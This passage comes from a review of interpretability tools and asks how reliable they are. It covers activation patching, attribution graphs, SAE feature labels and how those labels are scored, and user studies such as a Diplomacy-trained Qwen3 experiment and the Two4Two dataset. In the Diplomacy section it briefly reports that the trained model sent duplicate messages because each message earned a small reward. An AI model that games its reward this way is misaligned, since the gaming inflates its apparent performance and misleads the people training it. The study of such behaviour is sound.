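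Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. x reaches the output through h₃. h₁ also equals x but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

If we run the network on 1 and patch in the component of the activation for 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the stored input, but h₃ hasn't changed. The patch changes the output by activating h₂, which is normally inactive, and it can do this because h₁ differs between the two inputs.

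Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model completes texts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". DAS found a direction in a block of units in layer 8 that seemed to encode the order of the two names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but patching the whole block slightly strengthened the preference. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

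They also found a direction that passed their checks. It lies in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result. Patching it changed 74.8% of the answers, and 63.1% still changed after they removed its disconnected part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the check to h₃, the direction that is supposed to be genuine. Dropping its disconnected part and patching what remains gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would fail the check too. This calculation leaves the remaining direction at its shortened length. Scaling it back to length 1 gives an output of 5, but doing the same to the suspect direction also gives 5. The check can't distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output number. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the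 distinction artificial in their toy example, because rotating the coordinates swaps the two directions.

In GPT-2, patching the suspect direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage reduction in preference can exaggerate an effect, since a drop in the right answer's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% counts as a reduction of about 50%. This criticism is fair, but GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1. Nearly halving that preference on the logarithmic scale used here leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1, a substantial change even if the answer stays the same.

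The reply's argument about a second experiment, on recalling facts, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may only produce one particular answer. Testing it on other facts would have been more informative.

Both groups get similar results on the names task: patching in the block of units changes about 4% of answers, and patching in the residual stream changes 70% or more. They disagree mainly about whether a patch that works in an unexpected place is a false result or a discovery about the network. Patching the whole block is a better guide to what the model normally uses, and it supports Makelov and colleagues' caution. Emneby and colleagues reduce the risk of a false result by copying only values that occur naturally, but some risk remains, because the toy patch also copies a natural value and still produces a combination, (3, 2, 1),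 that no input would.

### From derivatives to arrows

An attribution graph avoids running a separate intervention for every arrow by using derivatives, which measure how much one quantity responds to a tiny change in another. Many graphs use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate what a block of units computes. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, give the influence of an earlier feature on a later one as

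influence = a × (d · J · e)

Here a is the earlier feature's activation, and d is the direction that feature adds to the model's activations. The matrix J describes how changes to those activations carry forward to the later layer, and e is the direction the later feature responds to.

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and the direction d = (1, 0.5), a "Texas" feature has e = (0.4, 0.2), and J passes changes on unaltered. The product in brackets is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and multiplying it by the activation of 3 gives an influence of 1.5. If the "Texas" feature's activation is 2, then according to the graph, 1.5 of it comes from "Dallas", and silencing "Dallas" would leave 0.5.

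That prediction assumes that the effect stays linear as the activation drops from its present value to zero. It also holds attention fixed, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model draws on. If silencing "Dallas" made the model draw on different words, the estimate would miss the consequences. The arrows are also specific to one prompt. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that even strong connections in the weights don't always hold in other contexts.

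### When different features switch on

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured another source of error. A TopK SAE gives every feature a score, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. An attribution graph normally assumes that the same features stay on after an intervention.

Suppose k is 2 and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, so only the first two are on. An intervention lowers the second score to 2.8. The graph predicts that this feature will fall from 3 to 2.8. Because 2.8 is below 2.9, the feature instead falls to 0, and the third feature rises from 0 to 2.9.

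In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each covering two successive layers, zeroing one feature changed which features were on in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing a feature by a tenth changed the selection less often, in 19% to 25% of cases. The SAEs belong to versions of Pythia with 70 million and 160 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards, so these rates may not hold for large models.

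Li's correction adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the top k again. For one pair of SAEs, this reduced the median relative error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no change. The standard graph was therefore only modestly better than predicting no change. For a pair of SAEs that keep every positive score, the error was much smaller, at 0.075 before the correction and 0.022 after it, because their features fall to zero gradually instead of changing abruptly.

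Better predictions of the features didn't lead to better predictions of the output. Li wrote the predicted features back into the smaller model and measured its preference for the correct verb form in sentences with, for example, singular or plural subjects. Over 4,893 interventions, the corrected graph's predictions of the change in this preference were off by 0.285 on average, and the standard graph's by 0.146. Predicting no change would have been off by 0.237.

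This happens because the SAE leaves out part of the model's activations. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction typically changes 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's own activations. Normally, a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess, but Li's test kept the old error, so the excess remained. A feature may therefore disappear after an intervention more because of the SAE's cutoff than because of a large change in the model. The output test covers one task and one pair of SAEs, and Li leaves open whether better feature predictions would help researchers find more faithful circuits.

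### Do the groups in a graph redirect the answer?

A graph can still be useful when some of its arrows are wrong. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran a larger version of the Dallas test on Gemma-2-2B. A program grouped and named features by how they responded to several related prompts. The researchers then suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another, letting attention change freely. The model switched to the other state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 swaps. Using random features from the same layers worked in 0.7% of swaps, and using the features with the most influence in the graph worked in 4.2%.

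With Dallas as the target, handmade groups labelled on Neuronpedia redirected 38 of 49 other states to Austin, compared with 40 for the automatic groups. This is good evidence that grouping features by meaning captures something that the size of the arrows doesn't show.

The program worked less consistently elsewhere, redirecting 77.8% of swaps between book authors, 41.7% between company founders and 18.9% between painters. These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried several combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked. They tested the random features the same way, so the comparison is fair, but a user who makes only one attempt can expect a lower success rate.

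The swaps also don't prove that the model goes from city to state to capital. Some combinations amplify features that directly promote the word "Austin", which could change the answer even if the "Texas" features had no effect.

### What each display supports

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw three distinctions. A model can represent information without using it. A component can be causally relevant, meaning that changing it changes the model's behaviour, without researchers knowing its role. And knowing the roles of several components doesn't establish how they are organized, such as which depends on which.

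| Display | What a user may infer from it alone | What would justify more |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy by layer | A probe can recover the property there, provided it also passes a suitable control | Removing the property and comparing the damage with random removal tests whether the model uses it |
| Live reading of a trait | The current activations resemble those that had this label in training | Moving the reading and checking the reply tests whether that direction is relevant |
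| Arrow between two features | The earlier feature probably influences the later one on this prompt, at least for small changes | Silencing the earlier feature and running the model again measures the actual effect |
| Chain of labelled groups | The model may work through these steps | Changing one group while controlling the next tests how the steps depend on each other |

A dashboard with sliders, such as TalkTuner, lets users change a direction in the model's activations and see whether the chatbot's answers change. If moving the age slider changes the chatbot's advice, the direction is relevant to the advice. To claim that the direction represents age, a user would also need to check that the changes suit the chosen age and that unrelated answers stay the same.

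A lack of change is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues point out that later parts of a model can partly compensate for a removed component, to a degree that varies with the input. A component may therefore matter in normal operation even if removing it has little effect.

The Dallas graph needs one more intervention to support its chain of steps. A researcher could silence the "Dallas" features while holding the "Texas" features at their usual level. If the model reaches the capital only through "Texas", it should still answer "Austin". If the answer changes, "Dallas" must also affect the answer by another route.

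## Can the written labels in feature browsers be trusted?

The swaps between state capitals relied on groups of features that a program or a person had named. Users of a feature browser depend on names even more. Neuronpedia has too many features to page through, so a researcher who wants a coffee feature searches for "coffee" and looks at the features with matching labels. If a feature is mislabeled, the search can miss it or return it for the wrong concept. Language models usually both write the labels and check them.

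### Writing and scoring a label

To label a feature, a program runs a large collection of text through the network, records where the feature is active, and keeps short passages with the active tokens marked. A language model then reads some of these passages and summarizes what the marked tokens have in common. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) gives the example of passages such as "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat", which lead to the label "Units of measurement". Some pipelines draw passages from the whole range of activation, but many use only those where the feature is most active.

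A second language model usually scores the label, in one of three ways. In simulation, the model uses the label to predict how active the feature is on every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. In detection, the model uses the label to predict whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model classifies them as fitting the label or not. Simulation takes a lot of compute, which is why researchers developed the other two.

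All three methods test only activation claims, not claims about a feature's effect on the output.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose a feature is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". In a collection of text, "stop" appears 1,000 times, including 50 times after "don't" and 30 times after "won't", so the feature is active 80 times. A label's precision is the share of places matching the label where the feature is active. Its recall is the share of the feature's activations that match the label.

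| Label | Uses it describes | Active uses among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1,000 | 80 | 80/1,000 = 0.08 | 80/80 = 1 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 50 | 50 | 50/50 = 1 | 50/80 = 0.625 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 80 | 80 | 80/80 = 1 | 80/80 = 1 |

If the ten top-activating examples all contain "don't stop", every label in the table fits all ten. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that asking people whether a label fits the top examples measures only recall. This test doesn't measure recall for weaker activations.

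Detection can miss the same mistake because the inactive passages usually come from a random sample, and few random passages contain "stop". A scorer given the label "stop" would accept the active passages and reject nearly all the others, so a label with a precision of 0.08 would look almost perfect. If the inactive passages contained phrases such as "bus stop" and "we stop here", the scorer would accept everything and do no better than chance.

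Correlation over all the text penalizes both kinds of mistake. If the collection has 100,000 words and we count the feature as either on or off, the correlation is 0.28 for "stop" and 0.79 for "stop after don't". The narrow label is a much better guide, even though it misses three of every eight activations.

### Two hundred random features

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) wanted to use Neuronpedia's labels as training data, so they first checked 200 random features by hand. The features came from a Gemma Scope 2 SAE with about 262,000 features, trained on layer 31 of Google's Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of the 200, the top-activating passages had no coherent pattern. Among the other 45, the label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22.

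Only 11.5% of the features therefore had both a clear pattern and an accurate label (95% interval roughly 8% to 17%). A better labelling model would hardly have helped with the 155 features that had no clear pattern, because their passages gave it nothing to describe. The 22 inaccurate labels are a different problem, because a person could see the patterns they misdescribed. Labels were accurate for only about half of the features with a clear pattern, though with just 45 such features, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 65%.

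One team made all these judgements, and it doesn't report how often two people agreed. This matters because one reader can see a loose theme where another sees none, as the annotators in the BERT study showed. The features were also chosen at random. A user searching for "coffee" would skip anything with a vague label, so the rate may be higher among features that people actually choose.

The researchers also had a language model filter the features, keeping those with a consistent pattern, a specific label and a match on at least seven of eight passages. Judging roughly from the sizes of their training sets, the filter appears to have kept between 14,000 and 26,000 features for layer 31, or 5% to 10% of the dictionary, which is close to the result of the hand check. For layer 16 of the same model, however, it kept at least 50,000, or 19%. The figure of 11.5% therefore shouldn't be generalized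 to Neuronpedia as a whole, or even to one model.

Features with low index numbers passed more often. Meng and colleagues connect this with Google's training method for these SAEs, which prioritizes low-numbered features. Someone browsing a Gemma Scope 2 SAE may do better by starting with those features.

### A score that ignores the label

A browser could hide bad labels if they reliably scored low. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested whether a simple rule could get a high score without using the label. Most of the test used fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for one SAE on GPT-2 small, the only SAE for which Chen found many stored runs. A typical run has 20 passages where the feature is active and five where it isn't.

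The way the program marks tokens reveals which passages are active. In an active passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In an inactive passage, it marks random tokens, as many as the average number of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up. That average includes tokens too weakly active to be marked, so inactive passages get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. In the run for feature 24047, every inactive passage has two marks and every active one has one, so counting the marks is enough to classify all 25 passages correctly.

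Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code and compared two rules with the language models' stored answers. The first rule requires knowing how many marks the inactive passages have, and rejects any passage with that number. The second doesn't require this, and accepts any passage with fewer marks than the highest count in the run. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active passages accepted and the share of inactive passages rejected. Guessing scores 0.5.

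| Features tested | Rule | Rule's accuracy | Language models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from GPT-2 small | Knows the number | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Another 500 from GPT-2 small | Highest count | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| 12 from Gemma 2 2B | Knows the number | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| 12 from Gemma 2 2B | Highest count | 0.837 | 0.794 |

The first rule has an unfair advantage because it uses a number from activations that a scorer is not given. The second rule is a fairer comparison, and it also outperformed the language models on GPT-2. On Gemma, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

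To test whether the language models used the shortcut in the data, Chen gave active and inactive passages the same pattern of marks, which reduced both counting rules to chance. Chen then reran one of the original scorers, Llama 3.1 70B, and its accuracy changed by only 0.001. Another scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did seem sensitive to the marks' position, since it accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the central token had no mark.

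Swapping the labels is the better control. Chen cut new passages at random positions for 49 of the GPT-2 features and had a commercial model, Jev, simulate the activations. Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the feature's own label, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's label. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. These labels contain some information about their features, but a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation in activation unexplained.

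A stored fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence that a label is good, because a rule that ignores the label can score higher. It is unclear whether such shortcuts also change which features rank highest. Chen's test found no effect, but it also found none when Chen planted a shortcut in the data.

### Scores that change with the passages

Even without shortcuts, a score is only useful for choosing features if it stays roughly the same when someone repeats the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), the researchers repeated the scoring with different passages, sources of text, labelling models and wordings of the same label. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation,

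ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose the variance in average scores between features is 0.01, and the variance in one feature's score from test to test is 0.03. The ICC is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03) = 0.25, so a quarter of the variation reflects lasting differences between features. The researchers treat values below 0.5 as poor. In each cell of the table, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

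| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of active passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Source of the text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the steadiest measure overall, but its top ten features changed when new passages were drawn from the same text. The top tens from two draws overlapped about as much as they would by chance, and the same was true of simulation. A researcher who picks the features whose labels score highest in a single run is therefore choosing largely at random.

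Rewording labels without changing their meaning also changed their fuzzing scores. This fault is separate from the one Chen found, because a scorer that ignored the label entirely would give the same score for any wording.

Part of this instability may be harmless. A feature that responds to program code should score differently on Wikipedia. The ICC can also be low because the features hardly differ in score, so a little noise can reorder them. But someone choosing features needs the top-ten lists to overlap, and these explanations don't make the lists more dependable.

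Average scores hide how much a label's score depends on the sample of passages. Across four sources of text, Pythia's mean detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688. The type of SAE also made little difference. For simulation on Pythia, the sample of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. If a new SAE gets slightly better label scores than an old one on a single sample of passages, the result may be luck.

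### Different measures, and random baselines

Researchers also judge SAEs by measures that don't involve labels, such as how sparse the features are. If these measures agreed with label scores, they could serve as a check. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, looked for such agreement in SAEs for image networks. They adapted simulation to images by having one model describe each patch and another predict the feature's activation from the descriptions. They compared the results with six other measures across 27 combinations of SAE type, image network and dataset.

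Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative, and only one of those was in the direction the researchers expected. Simulation did not correlate strongly with any other measure, including the monosemanticity score, which is also meant to capture whether a feature stands for one thing.

The comparison uses averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the measures would disagree about individual features. The descriptions also lose visual detail, which could lower the simulation score of a clear feature. The researchers tested their scores against people's and found a correlation of 0.62, but the test had 16 participants and covered two features. With 14 usable images, the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The safest conclusion is that the best SAE by one measure may not be the best by another.

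SAEs that have learned very little can also get high interpretability scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with partly random versions. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. Heap and colleagues (2026) randomized the language model instead. According to Chen, they found that SAEs on random transformers score close to SAEs on trained ones.

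The labels may still be correct despite these results. An untrained network still turns different words into different activations, so a feature could be active on a particular word and have a label that names that word. The probes on an untrained ELMo network and the random directions in BERT are earlier examples of this. A good score is evidence that the label predicts activation, but not that the network learned a concept during training, which is often what people want to know when they open a feature browser.

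### Showing raters more than the top examples

Oikarinen and colleagues later collected human ratings across a neuron's whole range of activation. This is expensive, since having people check one label against 50,000 photographs costs about $600. A small random sample costs less but is nearly useless for a rare concept. If 100 of the 50,000 photographs show a lizard, a random sample of 180 contains 0.36 of them on average.

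The final version of *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making some photographs more likely to be picked than others. SigLIP, an image-and-text model, estimates which photographs show the concept, and the program mostly picks photographs that should contribute a lot to the correlation between label and activation. It then corrects for the uneven sampling by weighting each photograph, so one that is ten times as likely to appear as it would be in a random sample counts a tenth as much.

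The second improvement deals with careless or confused raters, who were wrong about 23% of the time. Suppose that a concept appears in 5% of photographs and two of three raters say they see it. A majority vote would accept that answer. Bayes' rule gives

0.77² × 0.23 × 0.05 / (0.77² × 0.23 × 0.05 + 0.23² × 0.77 × 0.95) ≈ 0.15

So there is only a 15% chance that the concept is there, rising to 66% if all three raters say yes. The researchers used these probabilities in place of the votes. In their main analysis, they replaced the fixed 5% with SigLIP's estimate for each photograph.

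Choosing photographs this way reduced the number needed about 13-fold, and combining ratings this way reduced the number of raters about threefold. With both methods, testing 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels cost $2,160, compared with the roughly $90,000 it would have cost with the older approach.

The study found many bad labels. It compared five automatic labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image networks, and even the best method's labels had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the neurons' activations. That method, Linear Explanations, was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activation.

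The neurons may explain part of the low figure. Many are polysemantic, and each label in the study named a single concept. Even a correct label such as "lizard" can't reach a correlation of 1 if the neuron is more active on some lizards than on others. SAE features might do better, but the study didn't test any.

### Closer negatives and labels that change

A less demanding way to fix overly broad labels is to choose harder inactive passages. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) picked inactive sentences that were similar to the active ones. This is the "bus stop" test from the earlier example, and it exposed biases in existing labelling methods that easier sentences had not revealed. The study also used a program to revise each label repeatedly, exploring alternatives in a tree, and wrote labels as several components instead of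 one phrase. The paper reports that both changes improved the labels. A label with several components suits the "stop" feature well because it can include both "don't" and "won't".

An agent can go further by designing its own tests. MAIA, a language-model agent for image networks, can examine a neuron's top examples, generate new pictures and edit existing ones before choosing a label. MAIA did not beat simpler methods in the crowdsourced study, although its tests should in principle catch mistakes that top examples alone can't reveal. With SigLIP as the rater, MAIA's labels had average correlations of 0.140 and 0.150 on the two networks, compared with 0.241 and 0.297 for Linear Explanations. The researchers attribute this to a focus on highly activating images, which makes labels too specific, and to uneven quality across neurons. An agent therefore needs to test images from the middle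 of the activation range as well as the top. Similar agents now exist for SAE features, including SAGE, which proposes a label, tests it against activations and refines it.

Meng and colleagues tried to label features without examples. They added a feature's direction to the activations of a language model and trained the model to name the concept. After training on 48,000 filtered labels, the best version's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56.1% of unseen features that had passed the strictest filter, up from 1.2% before training. Sometimes the new label was more exact. For a feature most active on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the trained model's was "forever".

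Labels that agree with Neuronpedia's can still be wrong, because Neuronpedia's labels came from top examples and a model trained on them can learn their mistakes. The researchers acknowledge this and advise against treating the results as verified descriptions. The judge also used a loose standard, accepting any two labels that were directly associated.

### Tests without a label

Paulo and Belrose test features without using labels. In their intruder task, a person or a language model sees five passages, four of which activate a feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers tried the task themselves on 105 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and found the intruder 64% of the time. When the activating passages came from the top tenth of the feature's activation range, they were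 right 78% of the time.

The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order as the researchers (rank correlation 0.83), which makes the test practical for large numbers of features. The test also doesn't count a badly written label against a feature, or a lucky guess in a label's favor.

These features look far more coherent than those in the hand check. Only one in seven scored below 30%, whereas Meng and colleagues found no clear pattern in more than three-quarters of theirs. But the two SAEs are very different. One has about 32,000 features for a tiny model, and the other has 262,000 for a much larger one. The intruder task is also easier to pass. If three of the four active passages mention dogs and the fourth is about something else, a person still has an even chance of finding the intruder, but someone inspecting the four passages might reasonably call them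 incoherent.

The marks may also help people find the intruder. In active passages they are on the tokens that activate the feature, but in the intruder they are on random tokens. A person could notice that one passage has "the" and a comma marked, and choose it without understanding what the others share. Running the test with no marks, or with marks on plausible words in the intruder, would show how much this shortcut matters.

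Paulo and Belrose also used the task to test whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. This time all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength from the others. When four came from the most active tenth and one from the least active tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. The weakest examples often look different from the strongest, so a label based on the strongest may not fit them.

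## Do people reach correct conclusions about a model with these tools?

A person can understand many features correctly and still be wrong about the model they came from. Someone who trains or checks a model usually wants to make a claim about its behaviour, such as that it relies on the backgrounds of photographs or bluffs more after training. To test whether a tool helps with this, experimenters need a question with a known answer and a comparison group that answers it without the tool. The experiments on single units had both. Most of the evidence on whole models comes from methods that explain individual outputs, so its relevance to exploration tools has to be judged case by case.

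### How a Diplomacy player changed during training

One recent study closely resembles ordinary use of a feature browser. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other. They wanted to know how the model's play had changed, but each training run produced 3,200 game records of about 50,000 tokens, too much for anyone to read.

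They generated hypotheses in two ways. In the first, they fed 900 game records to Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active on the text the player had written. They kept features whose activity rose or fell over training, had a language model label them, and merged features with similar labels into "Meta-Features". One Meta-Feature combines four features related to Napoleon, empire and royal titles. In the second, language models summarized the games and proposed hypotheses from the summaries, without using SAE features.

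The SAE was therefore applied to Gemma's activations on the transcripts, although the model in training was Qwen3. An active "ultimatum" feature indicates that Gemma processed the text as something like an ultimatum, but it doesn't reveal what happened inside Qwen3 when it wrote that text. The study can test claims about Qwen3's behaviour but not about its components. Its results are still relevant to feature browsers, because people had to apply the same sort of labels. The SAE was also the same size as the one Meng and colleagues checked by hand, and came from the same layer of the same model.

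In the first user study, three developers of the Diplomacy training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing how the researchers had generated them. They judged a hypothesis helpful if they would want to explore it further and could, and interpretable if they could easily apply it to new examples.

The second study tested whether hypotheses helped people recognize a change in the model. Thirty-two volunteers saw pairs of excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and had to pick the later one. Each volunteer was meant to judge five pairs without help and then the same five with a hypothesis, such as that aggression increases with training. The researchers collected 277 answers covering 18 hypotheses. The last column of this table is a simple average over the hypotheses from each source.

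| Source of the hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated interpretable | Raised volunteers' accuracy | Average accuracy with a hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 1 of 6 | 32% |
| Meta-Features | 85% | 83% | 7 of 12 | 57% |
| Single SAE features | 63% | 72% | Not tested | Not tested |

Without a hypothesis, volunteers were right 48% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Some hypotheses helped a lot. Volunteers were right every time when told to look for talk of dividing the map into "your area" and "my area", 83% of the time with imperial role-play, and 80% with ultimatums. Other hypotheses lowered accuracy, to 20% for one about negotiating in foreign languages and 0% for one about the model having less trouble with its tools. Average accuracy across all 18 hypotheses was 49%, so giving a volunteer one at random would have barely helped.

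The three developers gave their highest helpfulness ratings to the hypotheses from summaries, which helped volunteers least. Only about four of their 42 ratings for these 14 hypotheses were unfavourable, but five of the six hypotheses that volunteers tested lowered accuracy. The paper doesn't report ratings for individual hypotheses, but all three developers must have approved of at least one of those five.

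### Why believable hypotheses did harm

Yan and colleagues suggest that the excerpts were too short. Each 250-token excerpt is about 0.5% of a game. A hypothesis that the model takes more risks may be true of whole games but impossible to apply to a few sentences. Several pairs for the foreign-language hypothesis contained no foreign language, and some of the other behaviours were subtle.

This explains why a hypothesis might not help, but not why accuracy fell to 20%, because people who find no evidence should go back to guessing. A hypothesis can also lead everyone to the same wrong answer. Suppose volunteers expect tool errors to become rarer, but the late excerpt happens to contain an error and the early one doesn't. Almost all of them would wrongly choose the early excerpt, whereas about half would have chosen correctly without the hypothesis. Each hypothesis had only five pairs, so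 two or three like this would be enough to push accuracy well below half.

Chance also affected the scores. If the answers were evenly split, each hypothesis received about eight, and guessing on eight questions gives scores with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. The scores varied by 29 points, so luck probably doesn't explain all the variation, but no single score is reliable. The paper also seems to compare every hypothesis with the same overall baseline of 48%, so a hypothesis with easy pairs could look helpful when it wasn't.

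For a Meta-Feature that was supposed to increase, the researchers centred the late excerpt on a place where one of its features was strongly active and chose the early one at random. A volunteer who recognized the behaviour would answer correctly even if the behaviour was equally common throughout training. The test therefore measures whether people can apply a label more than whether the claim about training is true. This also makes the foreign-language result more worrying, because if an excerpt centred on a strong activation contains no foreign language, the label probably doesn't describe what activated the feature.

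Language models were a poor substitute for human volunteers. Language-model judges did significantly better on a similar task with 26 of 29 Meta-Features, whereas only 7 of 12 raised people's accuracy at all.

The features did lead the researchers themselves to some correct conclusions. One feature tracked the command that ends a phase of the game. Its activity began to differ between a successful training run and a failed one at step 6, while the rewards diverged only at step 9. Other features led the researchers to notice that the model was writing duplicate diary entries. Duplicate messages were unsurprising because the model earned a small reward for every message it sent, but it earned nothing for diary entries. A simple text search confirmed that both kinds of duplicate became more common late in training.

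The researchers also added ten of the hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They report ten games per condition and a significant result (p = 0.006), but their test statistic matches the reported spread only if there were 20 games per condition. With ten, p would be about 0.06. The experiment also didn't compare the hypotheses with ordinary strategic advice, so it's weak evidence that the features caused the improvement.

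### Peeky and Stretchy

Researchers can be more certain of the correct answer when they build the dataset themselves. For *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) created Two4Two, a dataset of computer-generated images of two block-shaped animals called Peeky and Stretchy. One pair of legs is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. When the legs were in between, Stretchy was more likely to be red and Peeky to be blue, so colour could also help a network tell them apart. Block shape was also associated with the type of animal, but background and posture were not.

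The researchers then measured which attributes their trained network used by changing them one at a time. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of its classifications, changing the colour 7.1%, and changing the blocks' shape 3.9%. Changing the background or posture reversed nearly as many as changing the shape, but didn't push the network's score in a consistent direction, so the researchers counted those attributes as irrelevant.

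The researchers assigned 240 people, recruited online, to one of three displays with 50 images each. The first was a grid that sorted images by how confidently the network classified them and used no information from inside the network. The second used concepts, which are directions a program found in the activations of a middle layer. For each concept, it showed example images with the matching regions highlighted.

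The third display showed counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered to change the network's answer. This network turns an image x into a list of features z = φ(x) and computes the score w·z + b. Because the network is invertible, it can also turn any such list back into an image. Adding αw to the features raises the score by α(w·w). If w is (1, 2), for example, α = 0.2 raises the score by 0.2 × 5 = 1. The altered image φ⁻¹(z + αw) shows what that change looks like.

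Participants judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the 192 people whose responses passed the quality checks.

| Display | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 84.5 |
| Simple grid | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 | 80.8 |
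| Concepts | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, which was hard to see in the grid. But the altered images also slightly changed the background, and some people concluded that the background mattered. The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was small enough to be due to chance.

People who saw concepts did much worse than guessing. Someone who answered "relevant" every time would have scored 60%. More than half of the concept group did not realise that the legs, which define the two animals, mattered, and 81% wrongly thought that the background did. Many expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and consistently. Highlighting on an animal could also mean that its colour, shape or posture mattered, and people could not tell which from the display.

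Highlighted words on a feature page can be ambiguous in the same way, as the "coff" feature showed. However, the concepts in this experiment were only weakly related to the network's output, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.34. Better concepts, or a display that let people test them, might have helped. Sixt and colleagues had predicted that concepts would do worse than the grid, and they recommend the grid as a baseline for future studies.

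### Where saliency maps help

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that seem to have contributed most to a network's answer. Some methods make the map from activations or derivatives inside the network, but the user sees an explanation of one output. Researchers have tested saliency maps on people more often than most exploration tools, and the results depend heavily on the task.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 online workers and taught them to predict a classifier's answers. During training, participants saw images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted its answers for new images without maps. One classifier told huskies from wolves using the background, another identified types of leaf, and a third classified ordinary photographs, half of them wrongly. The table shows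 the percentage of correct predictions in the last of three sessions, where guessing would give 50%.

| Display during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Uninformative map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
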